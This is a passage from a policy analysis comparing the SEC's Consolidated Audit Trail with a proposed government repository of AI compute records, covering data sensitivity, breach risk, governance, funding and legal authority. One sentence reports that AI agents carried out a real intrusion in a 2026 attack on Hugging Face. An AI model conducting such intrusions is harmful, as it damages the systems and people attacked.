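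The proposed SEC takeover could simplify the legal question of whether the CAT's data collection counts as government action. The Cato Institute argues in a separate case that it does, even though the SROs run the system. That claim would need little argument if firms reported directly to the SEC, as Legis1 says they would under the proposal.

Cato also warns that the CAT gives other agencies a "blueprint" for surveillance, in which companies must collect sensitive data about their customers and the government demands access in case it needs the data later. A compute repository would follow that blueprint. But if it covered only very large jobs, it would be more like the cash reports that the Court upheld than a record of everyone's trading, and few of the customers would be private individuals. The operators might have a stronger claim than their customers, since they could object to searches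 of their own business records, as the Los Angeles hotels did.

### What a job record gives away

A job record contains no code, training data or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so stealing it wouldn't let anyone copy the model. It would still tell a competitor or a foreign government a lot:

| What the record shows | What an outsider could infer |
|---|---|
| Estimated FLOP | The approximate size of the model |
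| Number of chips and running time | What the run cost |
| Start and end dates | When a new model may be ready, or that a run may have failed |
| Name of the operator | Who supplies whom, and where the weights probably are |
| Changes over several months | Whether a developer is expanding or moving to another operator |

The size of a model follows fairly closely from the computation. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used the approximation that training takes 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. They found that the best use of a fixed amount of computation was about 20 tokens per parameter. If a developer followed that rule, then:

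N = √(FLOP ÷ 120)

For a run of 10^26 FLOP, this gives about 910 billion parameters. Developers often train a smaller model on more data because it is cheaper to run afterwards. At 100 tokens per parameter, the estimate falls to about 410 billion. An outsider who didn't know the ratio would still have a useful range. However, some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only that part.

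Rounding the FLOP figures wouldn't hide much about a model. The estimated number of parameters grows with the square root of the FLOP, so overstating the FLOP by 20% would raise the estimate by less than 10%. Rounding heavily enough to disguise the model would also make it hard to tell whether a developer had passed the legal limit.

The dates of computing runs can be as valuable as their sizes. A rival that saw a large run finish in May could bring forward its own release, and Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report because that evidence could help other developers move faster. The records would also interest investors. CoreWeave, a publicly traded cloud company, disclosed that Microsoft accounted for 62% of its revenue in 2024. Anyone who saw a customer that large start moving its jobs elsewhere could sell CoreWeave shares before the company disclosed the change, much as the EDGAR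 hackers traded on unpublished earnings.

Government work is harder to protect. An intelligence agency that rents chips wouldn't want its jobs in a repository, even under a code, because a sudden increase could coincide with a military operation. If classified jobs were exempt from reporting, the regulator's own accounting could still reveal them. The operator in the earlier example had 86.4 million chip-hours available over 90 days and reported 60 million. If about 10% of its capacity was normally idle, roughly 17.8 million chip-hours would be unaccounted for, equivalent to about 8,200 chips running around the clock. Anyone who stole the records could do this subtraction as easily as the regulator. It would be safer to put classified work in separate data centers, leave their chips out of the total, and have officials with security clearances inspect them.

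### Codes with few customers behind them

A code hides a customer's identity only if it could belong to any of many customers. The CAT contains about 4.2 million US companies and other legal entities, so knowing that one of them bought a certain stock doesn't reveal which one it was. But 37,627 of them had a Legal Entity Identifier, a code that anyone can look up in a public register. In January, the SEC decided to keep those identifiers, partly because they help regulators recognize companies.

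Perhaps ten developers could pay for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Suppose one of them announces that it trained a new model at Operator A in the spring. Anyone with a stolen copy of the index would look for a large customer at Operator A between March and May and find C-900. They could then read everything else under that code, including runs the developer had never announced. This is SIFMA's complaint about the CCID, except that here someone could use press coverage to connect the code to a name.

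The regulator could give every customer a new code each quarter. A thief who identified C-900 would then learn about only three months of jobs. But central records are most useful for finding slow runs. A developer who used four operators and stayed just under the speed limit at each would need 273 days, so its jobs would appear under at least three codes. To add them up, the regulator would need a list connecting the old codes to the new ones. It could keep that list in an isolated database, as the CAT does with its TIDs, and use it only to calculate the running totals. A thief would then have to break into both databases to follow a customer from one quarter to the next. New codes still wouldn't completely hide the largest developers, because their size alone distinguishes them.

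### One store or many sites

A central repository adds another copy of the records for attackers to target, because operators will keep their own logs whatever the regulator does. A common argument against a central repository is that it creates a single target, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warned in 2024, but operators are targets too.

Suppose that ten operators each hold a tenth of the records, and that every site, including the regulator's, has a 5% chance of a serious breach in any year. If the breaches are independent:

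| | Operators only | Operators and a central copy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a breach somewhere | 40% | 43% |
| Average share of records exposed per year | 5% | 10% |
| Chance that all records leak | Practically zero | 5% |

The central copy doubles the average exposure and makes it possible to lose all the records in one breach, but it hardly changes how often breaches happen. The 5% is a guess, and the risk probably differs between record holders. Large cloud companies spend heavily on security, while a regulator could keep a small database on a few machines with very limited access. But a spy who wants to know what every developer is doing would put much more effort into breaking into the central database.

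Breaches at different operators may not be independent either. If several operators use the same scheduling software, one flaw could expose them all to attack. AI makes it easier to attack many sites at once, and the 2026 attack on Hugging Face that Apollo Research cited shows that AI agents can already carry out real intrusions.

With a central index, a breach at the regulator would expose codes and daily totals but not the separate jobs or the customers' names. That is a real improvement for small customers and a modest one for the biggest developers. Requests for records would expose the least at first, but this advantage shrinks if the regulator keeps every file it receives. After a few years, those files could amount to a disorganized central repository that nobody had designed or secured as one. Having inspectors examine records without taking copies would avoid this.

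Compute records also become less sensitive with age, whereas a Social Security number can identify someone for life. The size of a training run is much less of a secret once the developer has released several newer models. The regulator could move records older than a year or two to machines with no network connection. Investigators could still search them if an old run became important, but they would have to go to the machine to do it.

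## Who owns, governs and pays for the repository

Whoever controls a repository decides who can search it, how long it keeps records and how much to spend on protecting them. The SEC sets the CAT's requirements, the SROs own the system and approve its budget, and broker-dealers pay most of its costs. This arrangement has led to two lawsuits over funding and to the SEC's November 2026 proposal to take over the system.

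### One vote for each exchange

The SROs own the CAT in equal shares through a Delaware company, Consolidated Audit Trail, LLC. FINRA CAT works for that company as a contractor. Each SRO has one vote on an operating committee, which generally meets every two weeks and makes almost all decisions.

Older systems had simpler arrangements. The SROs owned OATS and COATS, and SEC staff asked them for data when they needed it. FINRA owns the system that SEC staff use to get blue sheet data and licenses it to the SEC. SEC staff can search the CAT directly, but the SEC doesn't own it or pay for it.

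Most exchanges belong to a few companies, and a company with several exchanges gets a vote for each. The SEC's concept release of April 2026 lists 27 SROs, which divide up as follows:

| Owner | Votes |
|---|---|
| Cboe | 6 |
| Nasdaq | 6 |
| New York Stock Exchange | 5 |
| Miami International (MIAX) | 4 |
| Five other exchanges | 5 |
| FINRA | 1 |

FINRA has complained that the four exchange groups hold 21 of the 27 votes and can impose costs on the other SROs. An ordinary decision needs 14 votes, so any three of the groups can pass one on their own. A decision that requires two-thirds support needs 18, one more than the three largest groups hold together.

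The complaint is partly about money. When a trade takes place on an exchange, that exchange owes the SROs' share of the CAT fee. FINRA owes that share when the trade takes place elsewhere, such as in a broker-dealer's own trading system. About half of US stock trading now happens off the exchanges, so FINRA owes a large part of the SROs' fees but still has one vote. However, FINRA's subsidiary is the CAT's contractor and receives part of what the SROs spend on the CAT.

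The SROs use a different voting system for another joint project, the plan for publishing prices from all the stock markets. Each exchange group gets one vote, plus a second if it has had more than 15% of the market for long enough. Citadel recommended a similar system for the CAT in 2023. Under such a system, the SROs in the table would have ten votes before any second votes were added, and the four groups would have four of the ten.

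Broker-dealers have no vote. Some sit on an advisory committee, whose members can attend meetings, receive information and give their views. However, the SROs can vote to meet without them. Citadel says the operating committee can ignore the advisory committee's recommendations and has done so.

The SEC can't simply give the brokers votes. In *Nasdaq v. SEC* (2022), a case about the joint plan for publishing prices, a federal appeals court in Washington held that Section 11A of the Securities Exchange Act, which authorizes such plans, allows only SROs to vote on the committees that run them. To give brokers votes, the SEC would have to stop using a joint plan or get Congress to change the law.

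### Why the bill kept growing

Suppose the SEC wants a new search tool that will cost $3 million a year. Its staff would use the tool, but the money wouldn't come from the SEC's budget, so the agency wouldn't have to give up anything else to get it. If the SROs could recover their share from brokers, they would have little financial reason to resist. The brokers would have a strong reason to object, but they wouldn't have a vote on the decision.

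This is SIFMA's main explanation for the CAT's overruns, and it is plausible but incomplete. Trading grew much faster than anyone expected, and the SEC approved the first large savings in December 2024, when brokers were still paying under the old arrangement. Most of the cuts came later, after the brokers had won in court. Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) quotes the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, as saying that the CAT "must be more efficient and cost-effective, especially after the recent decision". The threat of losing the funding seems to have encouraged these cuts, though Atkins, who had become chairman only in April 2025, wanted a cheaper system anyway.

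### How the 2023 funding order failed

For years the SROs covered the CAT's costs themselves while they argued with the industry over what brokers should contribute. On September 6, 2023, the SEC approved a formula that split the CAT costs assigned to each trade equally among the buyer's broker, the seller's broker, and the exchange (or FINRA). But an exchange could pass its share on to its members through a new fee, and if every SRO did that, brokers would pay for the whole system.

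The commissioners disagreed about the order. Lizarraga (2023), in *Statement on Order Approving CAT Revised Funding Model*, supported it and pointed out that the SEC was already using the data to write rules and study how well brokers' customers fared. In Columbia Law School's *SEC Commissioner Criticizes Funding for Consolidated Audit Trail*, an opposing commissioner accepted that no way of dividing the cost was ideal, but objected that the SEC had not set a realistic limit on the cost itself, most of which investors would end up paying.

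The American Securities Association and Citadel Securities challenged the order in the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Atlanta. On July 25, 2025, the court vacated it, for two main reasons:

- **The pass-through.** The SEC hadn't adequately justified letting the SROs shift their entire share to brokers.
- **The economic analysis.** The SEC had relied on its analysis from 2016, although the CAT had turned out to cost far more than that analysis assumed.

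Both are failures of explanation, and an agency that loses on these grounds can usually try again with better reasons. The court temporarily put its decision on hold so that the SEC could do a new analysis.

The system still had to run every trading day, so the SROs kept it going with reserves built up from fees collected under the order the court had just thrown out. Citadel objected, and in January 2026 petitioned the SEC to limit how the SROs could build up and use such reserves. The SEC replied in February that the petition raised important questions, which it would consider in its wider review, but that it wouldn't write a rule immediately. It later said that neither the court's decision nor the CAT's plan had prohibited the SROs from spending the money.

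The reserves prevented a shutdown, but using them meant that the winners of the lawsuit went on funding the system with money they had already paid. Nobody had decided beforehand what should happen to that money.

### What the March 2026 order changed

The SROs' company filed its replacement formula on September 5, 2025 (Federal Register, 2026). The SEC opened formal proceedings on it that November and approved it on March 16, 2026.

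The new formula keeps the three equal shares but bars SROs from creating a fee that passes their third directly to their members. An exchange can still raise its ordinary fees to recover the cost of its regulatory work if it shows the SEC that the increase is reasonable and fair.

The fee depends on the number of shares in a trade. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* explains how the formula converts different securities into "equivalent shares":

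| What someone trades | Equivalent shares |
|---|---|
| 1,000 exchange-listed shares | 1,000 |
| 10 options contracts, each for 100 shares | 1,000 |
| 1,000 over-the-counter shares | 10 |

Each over-the-counter share counts as only a hundredth of an equivalent share because many of these shares trade in very large numbers at less than a dollar each. For May to December 2026, the rate for brokers was $0.000001 per equivalent share, according to a fee filing by the exchange 24X in the Federal Register (2026). On a trade of 1,000 listed shares, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker would each pay a tenth of a cent. That is too little for most individual investors to notice, but a trading firm that handles a billion listed shares a day would pay $1,000 a day.

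The SEC also gave the formula an end date of March 31, 2028, after which nobody may bill brokers for the CAT. The agency thought it was too early for a permanent formula while it was reviewing the whole system, and it wanted to keep the CAT stable in the meantime. If nothing replaces the formula by then, the SROs will have to cover the full cost, either from their own funds or through their ordinary fees.

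### The second lawsuit

The American Securities Association and others challenged the new order in the Eleventh Circuit within days, in case No. 26-10936. The court doesn't appear to have ruled as of early December 2026. In this case, it could decide two questions it avoided in 2025.

One legal question is whether Congress authorized the CAT. The SEC relies on Section 11A, which lets it require SROs to act jointly in running the national market system, and on Section 17, which lets it prescribe the records and reports that exchanges and brokers must produce. Both sections are broad, and the SEC can fairly argue that an audit trail is a set of reports. Opponents reply that neither section mentions a permanent database of everybody's trades, and that Congress would have said so if it had wanted one.

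The other question is whether a federal agency can have private companies pay for a system it uses, without asking Congress for the money. The Constitution bars anyone from drawing money from the Treasury without an appropriation made by law. Brokers pay CAT fees to the SROs' company, so the money never enters the Treasury. The SEC's critics object that this gives the agency a large surveillance system that Congress never votes on.

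Two recent Supreme Court decisions help the SEC a little. In 2024 the Court upheld the funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its money from the Federal Reserve instead of an annual appropriation. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) it upheld a phone and internet subsidy fund that telecommunications companies pay into and a private company helps run. But Congress had written both arrangements into law. The 1996 law behind the subsidy fund requires companies to contribute, while no law requires brokers to contribute to the CAT.

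The proposed takeover might make the funding question moot before the court rules on it. The question of authority would remain, because the SEC would still need the power to demand the data.

### The proposal of November 2026

In August, Atkins told the SROs to expect changes to the CAT. He wrote in *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT* (2026) that the SEC had received hundreds of comments on its concept release, and that one theme was that investors and firms wanted the agency to take more responsibility for managing and funding the system. He had told the staff to look for ways to pay for the CAT, draft a new rule, and work out what the SEC would need to run it.

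The SEC published the proposal on November 20. Randall reported that it would replace Rule 613 with a new Rule 17a-26. Exchanges and brokers would send substantially the same data as they do now, but to the SEC or a "designee" instead of the SROs' company. Firms' daily reporting would probably change little, since Atkins wanted to keep the existing system and specifications. The joint plan and its operating committee would end.

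The SEC would pay for the CAT out of its annual appropriation from Congress. Under Section 31 of the Exchange Act, the agency recovers that appropriation through fees on securities sales. It charges the SROs, which charge their members, which usually charge their customers. SIFMA's *The CAT's Out of Sync* acknowledges that the industry would still pay through these fees, but argues that the SEC would have a better reason to control costs.

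The table shows who would pay for the $3 million search tool under each set of rules:

| Rules | SROs | Brokers | SEC's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order, before any pass-through | $1 million | $2 million | Nothing |
| 2023 order, if SROs passed on their full share | Nothing | $3 million | Nothing |
| March 2026 order | $1 million | $2 million | Nothing |
| November 2026 proposal | Nothing directly | Nothing directly | $3 million, which Section 31 fees then repay |

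The spending in the last row reduces what the SEC can spend on other work, even though the industry repays the money, because Congress limits the agency's total spending. A $3 million search tool leaves $3 million less for examiners or lawyers. This effect would be weaker if Congress set aside a separate sum that the SEC could use only for the CAT.

The change would also redistribute the cost among investors, because Section 31 fees depend on the dollar value of a sale, while CAT fees depend on the number of shares. A $10,000 sale consists of 10,000 shares of a $1 stock or 20 shares of a $500 stock. The Section 31 fee is the same in both cases, but the CAT fee is 500 times as large for the $1 stock.

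### Supporters and doubters

Exchanges and brokers have fought over CAT fees for years, but they largely agree that Congress should fund the CAT by appropriation. SIFMA, FINRA, Citadel and the exchange operators Nasdaq, Cboe and MEMX all backed this when the SEC asked in April, according to Legis1. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Comment Letter in Response to the SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail Concept Release* makes the most developed argument, which is that Congress would oversee the budget, an existing law would settle how to divide the cost, and taxpayers would pay nothing extra. The committee also wanted the SEC to move quickly by adding the CAT to its 2027 budget request.

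All six of those organizations either pay for the CAT now or represent firms that do, so their agreement carries less weight. It shows that the current arrangement has few supporters, but not that the SEC would run the system more cheaply.

Some supporters also want conditions. SIFMA suggested that FINRA CAT could continue to operate the system, but for the SEC. Nasdaq and Cboe want all SROs to have equal access to the data, which they need to police their own markets. In April, the SEC had asked whether exchanges, most of which are run for profit, should get free use of a government-funded system or pay for a license. It also asked whether charging firms it regulates would create a conflict of interest.

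The strangest endorsement came from the American Securities Association, whose president called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" that exposed Americans to government surveillance. The association may reasonably care more about removing names and ending the fees, but the proposal would worsen the surveillance problem by putting the information directly in the government's hands. The SEC is also not obviously a safer place to keep the data. Randall mentions a recent lapse with sensitive data at the agency, which had strengthened calls to take investors' identifiers out of the CAT.

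### If Congress doesn't pay

Congress has to renew an appropriation every year and can give an agency less than it asks for. The CAT's 2026 budget equals about 7% of the roughly $2.1 billion the SEC received for fiscal 2025. If Congress transferred the CAT to the SEC without the extra money, the SEC would have to find that amount elsewhere.

A regulator can end up with much less money than the White House requests for it. For fiscal 2013, the year of the CFTC's failed search for the London Whale, the White House requested $308 million for the agency. After across-the-board cuts, the CFTC had about $195 million. With more money, it might have fixed its swap data sooner.

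Government shutdowns are another risk. During the October and November 2025 shutdown, the SEC sent home about nine-tenths of its staff, but the CAT was in no danger because the SROs funded it. Under the proposal, the SEC would have to pay its contractor far enough in advance to cover a funding gap of several weeks.

The schedule leaves little room for delay. Atkins expected the transition to last until late 2027, about three months before the SROs lose the right to bill brokers. The federal fiscal year starts in October, but Congress often fails to pass its annual spending bills by then and passes a stopgap law instead. Stopgaps generally hold agencies to the previous year's spending and don't let them start anything new. If that happened in October 2027, the SEC might have a final rule and no money to carry it out.

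The proposal is also not yet a rule. The comment period under File No. S7-2026-40 closes in January, and the SEC hasn't said when it will decide.

### Four ways to run a compute repository

Exchanges co-own the CAT partly because they use it to police their members. Compute operators have nobody to police, so a cloud company has no reason to look at its competitors' job records, and a regulator has good reasons not to let it. The strongest argument for joint ownership of the CAT therefore does not apply to a compute repository.

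There are at least four arrangements to compare. The last is a way of paying that a regulator could combine with any of the others.

| Arrangement | Incentives | Independence | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry consortium | Members keep costs down if they pay, but gain nothing from finding violations | Weak, since operators would hold the evidence about themselves and their rivals | Needs close supervision by an agency, and perhaps protection from antitrust law |
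| Contractor | Depends on the contract; extra work can mean extra income | Depends on who its other clients are | An ordinary government contract, once the agency has authority and money |
| Government agency | Must weigh the repository against its other work | Free of the industry, but exposed to politics and budget cuts | Clearest, if a law gives it the job |
| Licensing fee | Operators see the cost and complain if it rises | Steady income, but large payers may gain influence | Congress must authorize both the fee and how the agency spends it |

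**A consortium** would be quick to set up, because the operators already understand the data. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out chips and also develop AI models, so they would be running a database of their competitors' training runs. If every company that owned a data center had a vote, an operator could also gain votes by putting each site in a separate subsidiary. FINRA has complained about a similar problem with the exchange groups.

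A consortium also raises a constitutional problem. Courts have been wary of letting companies regulate their competitors since *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. A consortium would probably be constitutional if it only collected reports under an agency that made the decisions, but it might not be if it decided for itself which operators to investigate.

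**A contractor** can have skills that a new agency lacks, and the agency can replace it, though the CAT's experience with Thesys shows that doing so is expensive. The agency should therefore own the software, data format and documentation so that a new contractor doesn't have to start from scratch.

An independent host is harder to find for compute records than for trading records. FINRA CAT rents its computing from Amazon, which has no stake in what the trading records show. If Amazon hosted a compute repository, it would hold records of its own computing jobs and those of its customers and competitors. Encryption would help, but the repository would be small enough for the regulator to run on its own machines.

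**An agency** would be the easiest to hold responsible, since it would set the requirements, use the records and answer for the cost. The $18 million a year estimated earlier, which includes operators' spending, is less likely to alarm Congress than the CAT's cost. The danger with such a small budget is neglect. An agency under pressure could keep the database running but leave the analysts' jobs unfilled, without formally changing the program.

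An agency is also closest to elected politicians. An administration that wanted to harm a particular developer could learn a lot from its job records. A consortium or an outside contractor might resist an improper request, although either would have to comply with a lawful one. This is an advantage of outside ownership, but Congress could get much of the same protection by putting the repository in an agency whose head the president can't easily dismiss, if the courts still allow that, or by using the inspector general's checks suggested earlier.

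**A licensing fee** would be tiny. If operators paid the whole $18 million and had ten million chips between them, the fee would be:

$18,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = $1.80 per chip per year

That is less than the price of renting one chip for one hour. Charging by the chip would be better than charging by the job, because a fee for each job would give operators a reason to leave jobs out of the records, and the chip count has to come from an outside source anyway.

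A regulator funded by fees may come to depend on the companies it charges. Before the financial crisis, the Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings banks it oversaw, and one of them, Washington Mutual, supplied more than a tenth of its revenue. Banks could also switch to another regulator and take their fees with them. Washington Mutual failed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the office. If there were ten compute operators, each would supply a tenth of the fees on average, about the same share as Washington Mutual. The fee should therefore be compulsory, and no operator should be able to choose its regulator.

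The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a better arrangement. It recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it licenses, but Congress still approves the budget each year. Section 31 fees fund the SEC in much the same way. A compute regulator funded like this couldn't raise its spending just by raising its fee, and taxpayers wouldn't have to cover the cost. A government shutdown could still interrupt its funding, so it would need a small reserve.

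I would expect an agency that owns the repository, perhaps with a contractor to run it, to cause fewer conflicts than a consortium.

### What a compute law should settle

The SEC adopted Rule 613 in 2012, and opponents are still arguing in court that the agency had no power to do so. The SEC had one law about market-wide systems and another about brokers' records to support the rule, and a compute regulator would start with less legal authority than that.

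The Commerce Department based its September 2024 reporting proposal on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for managing supplies in wartime and other emergencies. Its January 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers relied on the law that gives the president emergency powers over foreign threats. Both laws let the government ask companies for some information. Neither mentions a permanent record of computing jobs, and the emergency powers law wouldn't cover an American developer that trains a model in its own data center.

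Courts have also become less willing to read old laws broadly. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to interpret laws for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. A repository that costs $18 million a year might not count as a major question, but a judge could see it as the first step towards controlling who may train an AI model and require clear permission from Congress.

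A law creating a repository of compute records would need a separate provision for funding. Federal law generally requires officials to deposit in the Treasury any money the government receives, and an agency can't spend that money without an appropriation. So a regulator with the power to collect job records, but no power over fees, couldn't bill the operators and keep the proceeds. It might instead have a private company collect the money, as the SEC did, but that would invite the same lawsuit.

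Most of the CAT's disputes over governance concern points that a statute could have decided in advance:

| Dispute over the CAT | What a compute law could specify |
|---|---|
| Whether the SEC had the power to require it | Who must report, which jobs, and to whom |
| Whether exchanges could pass on their share | Who pays, and whether they may charge customers for it |
| What to do with the reserves | How large a reserve may be, and who gets the money back |
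| Whether exchanges should have free access | Who may search the records, and for what purpose |
| What limits the cost | A yearly cap that only Congress can raise |

If the statute fixed the reporting threshold at 10^24 FLOP, Congress would have to pass another law each time chips or training methods changed. It would be safer to put the threshold and the format in regulations, and to keep the repository's powers, its purposes and who pays for it in the statute.

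The law should also provide for a lapse in funding. It could require operators to keep their own logs even when the central repository is down, and to send in the missing records once it is running again. A six-week lapse would then delay the regulator's searches but leave no permanent gap in the records.
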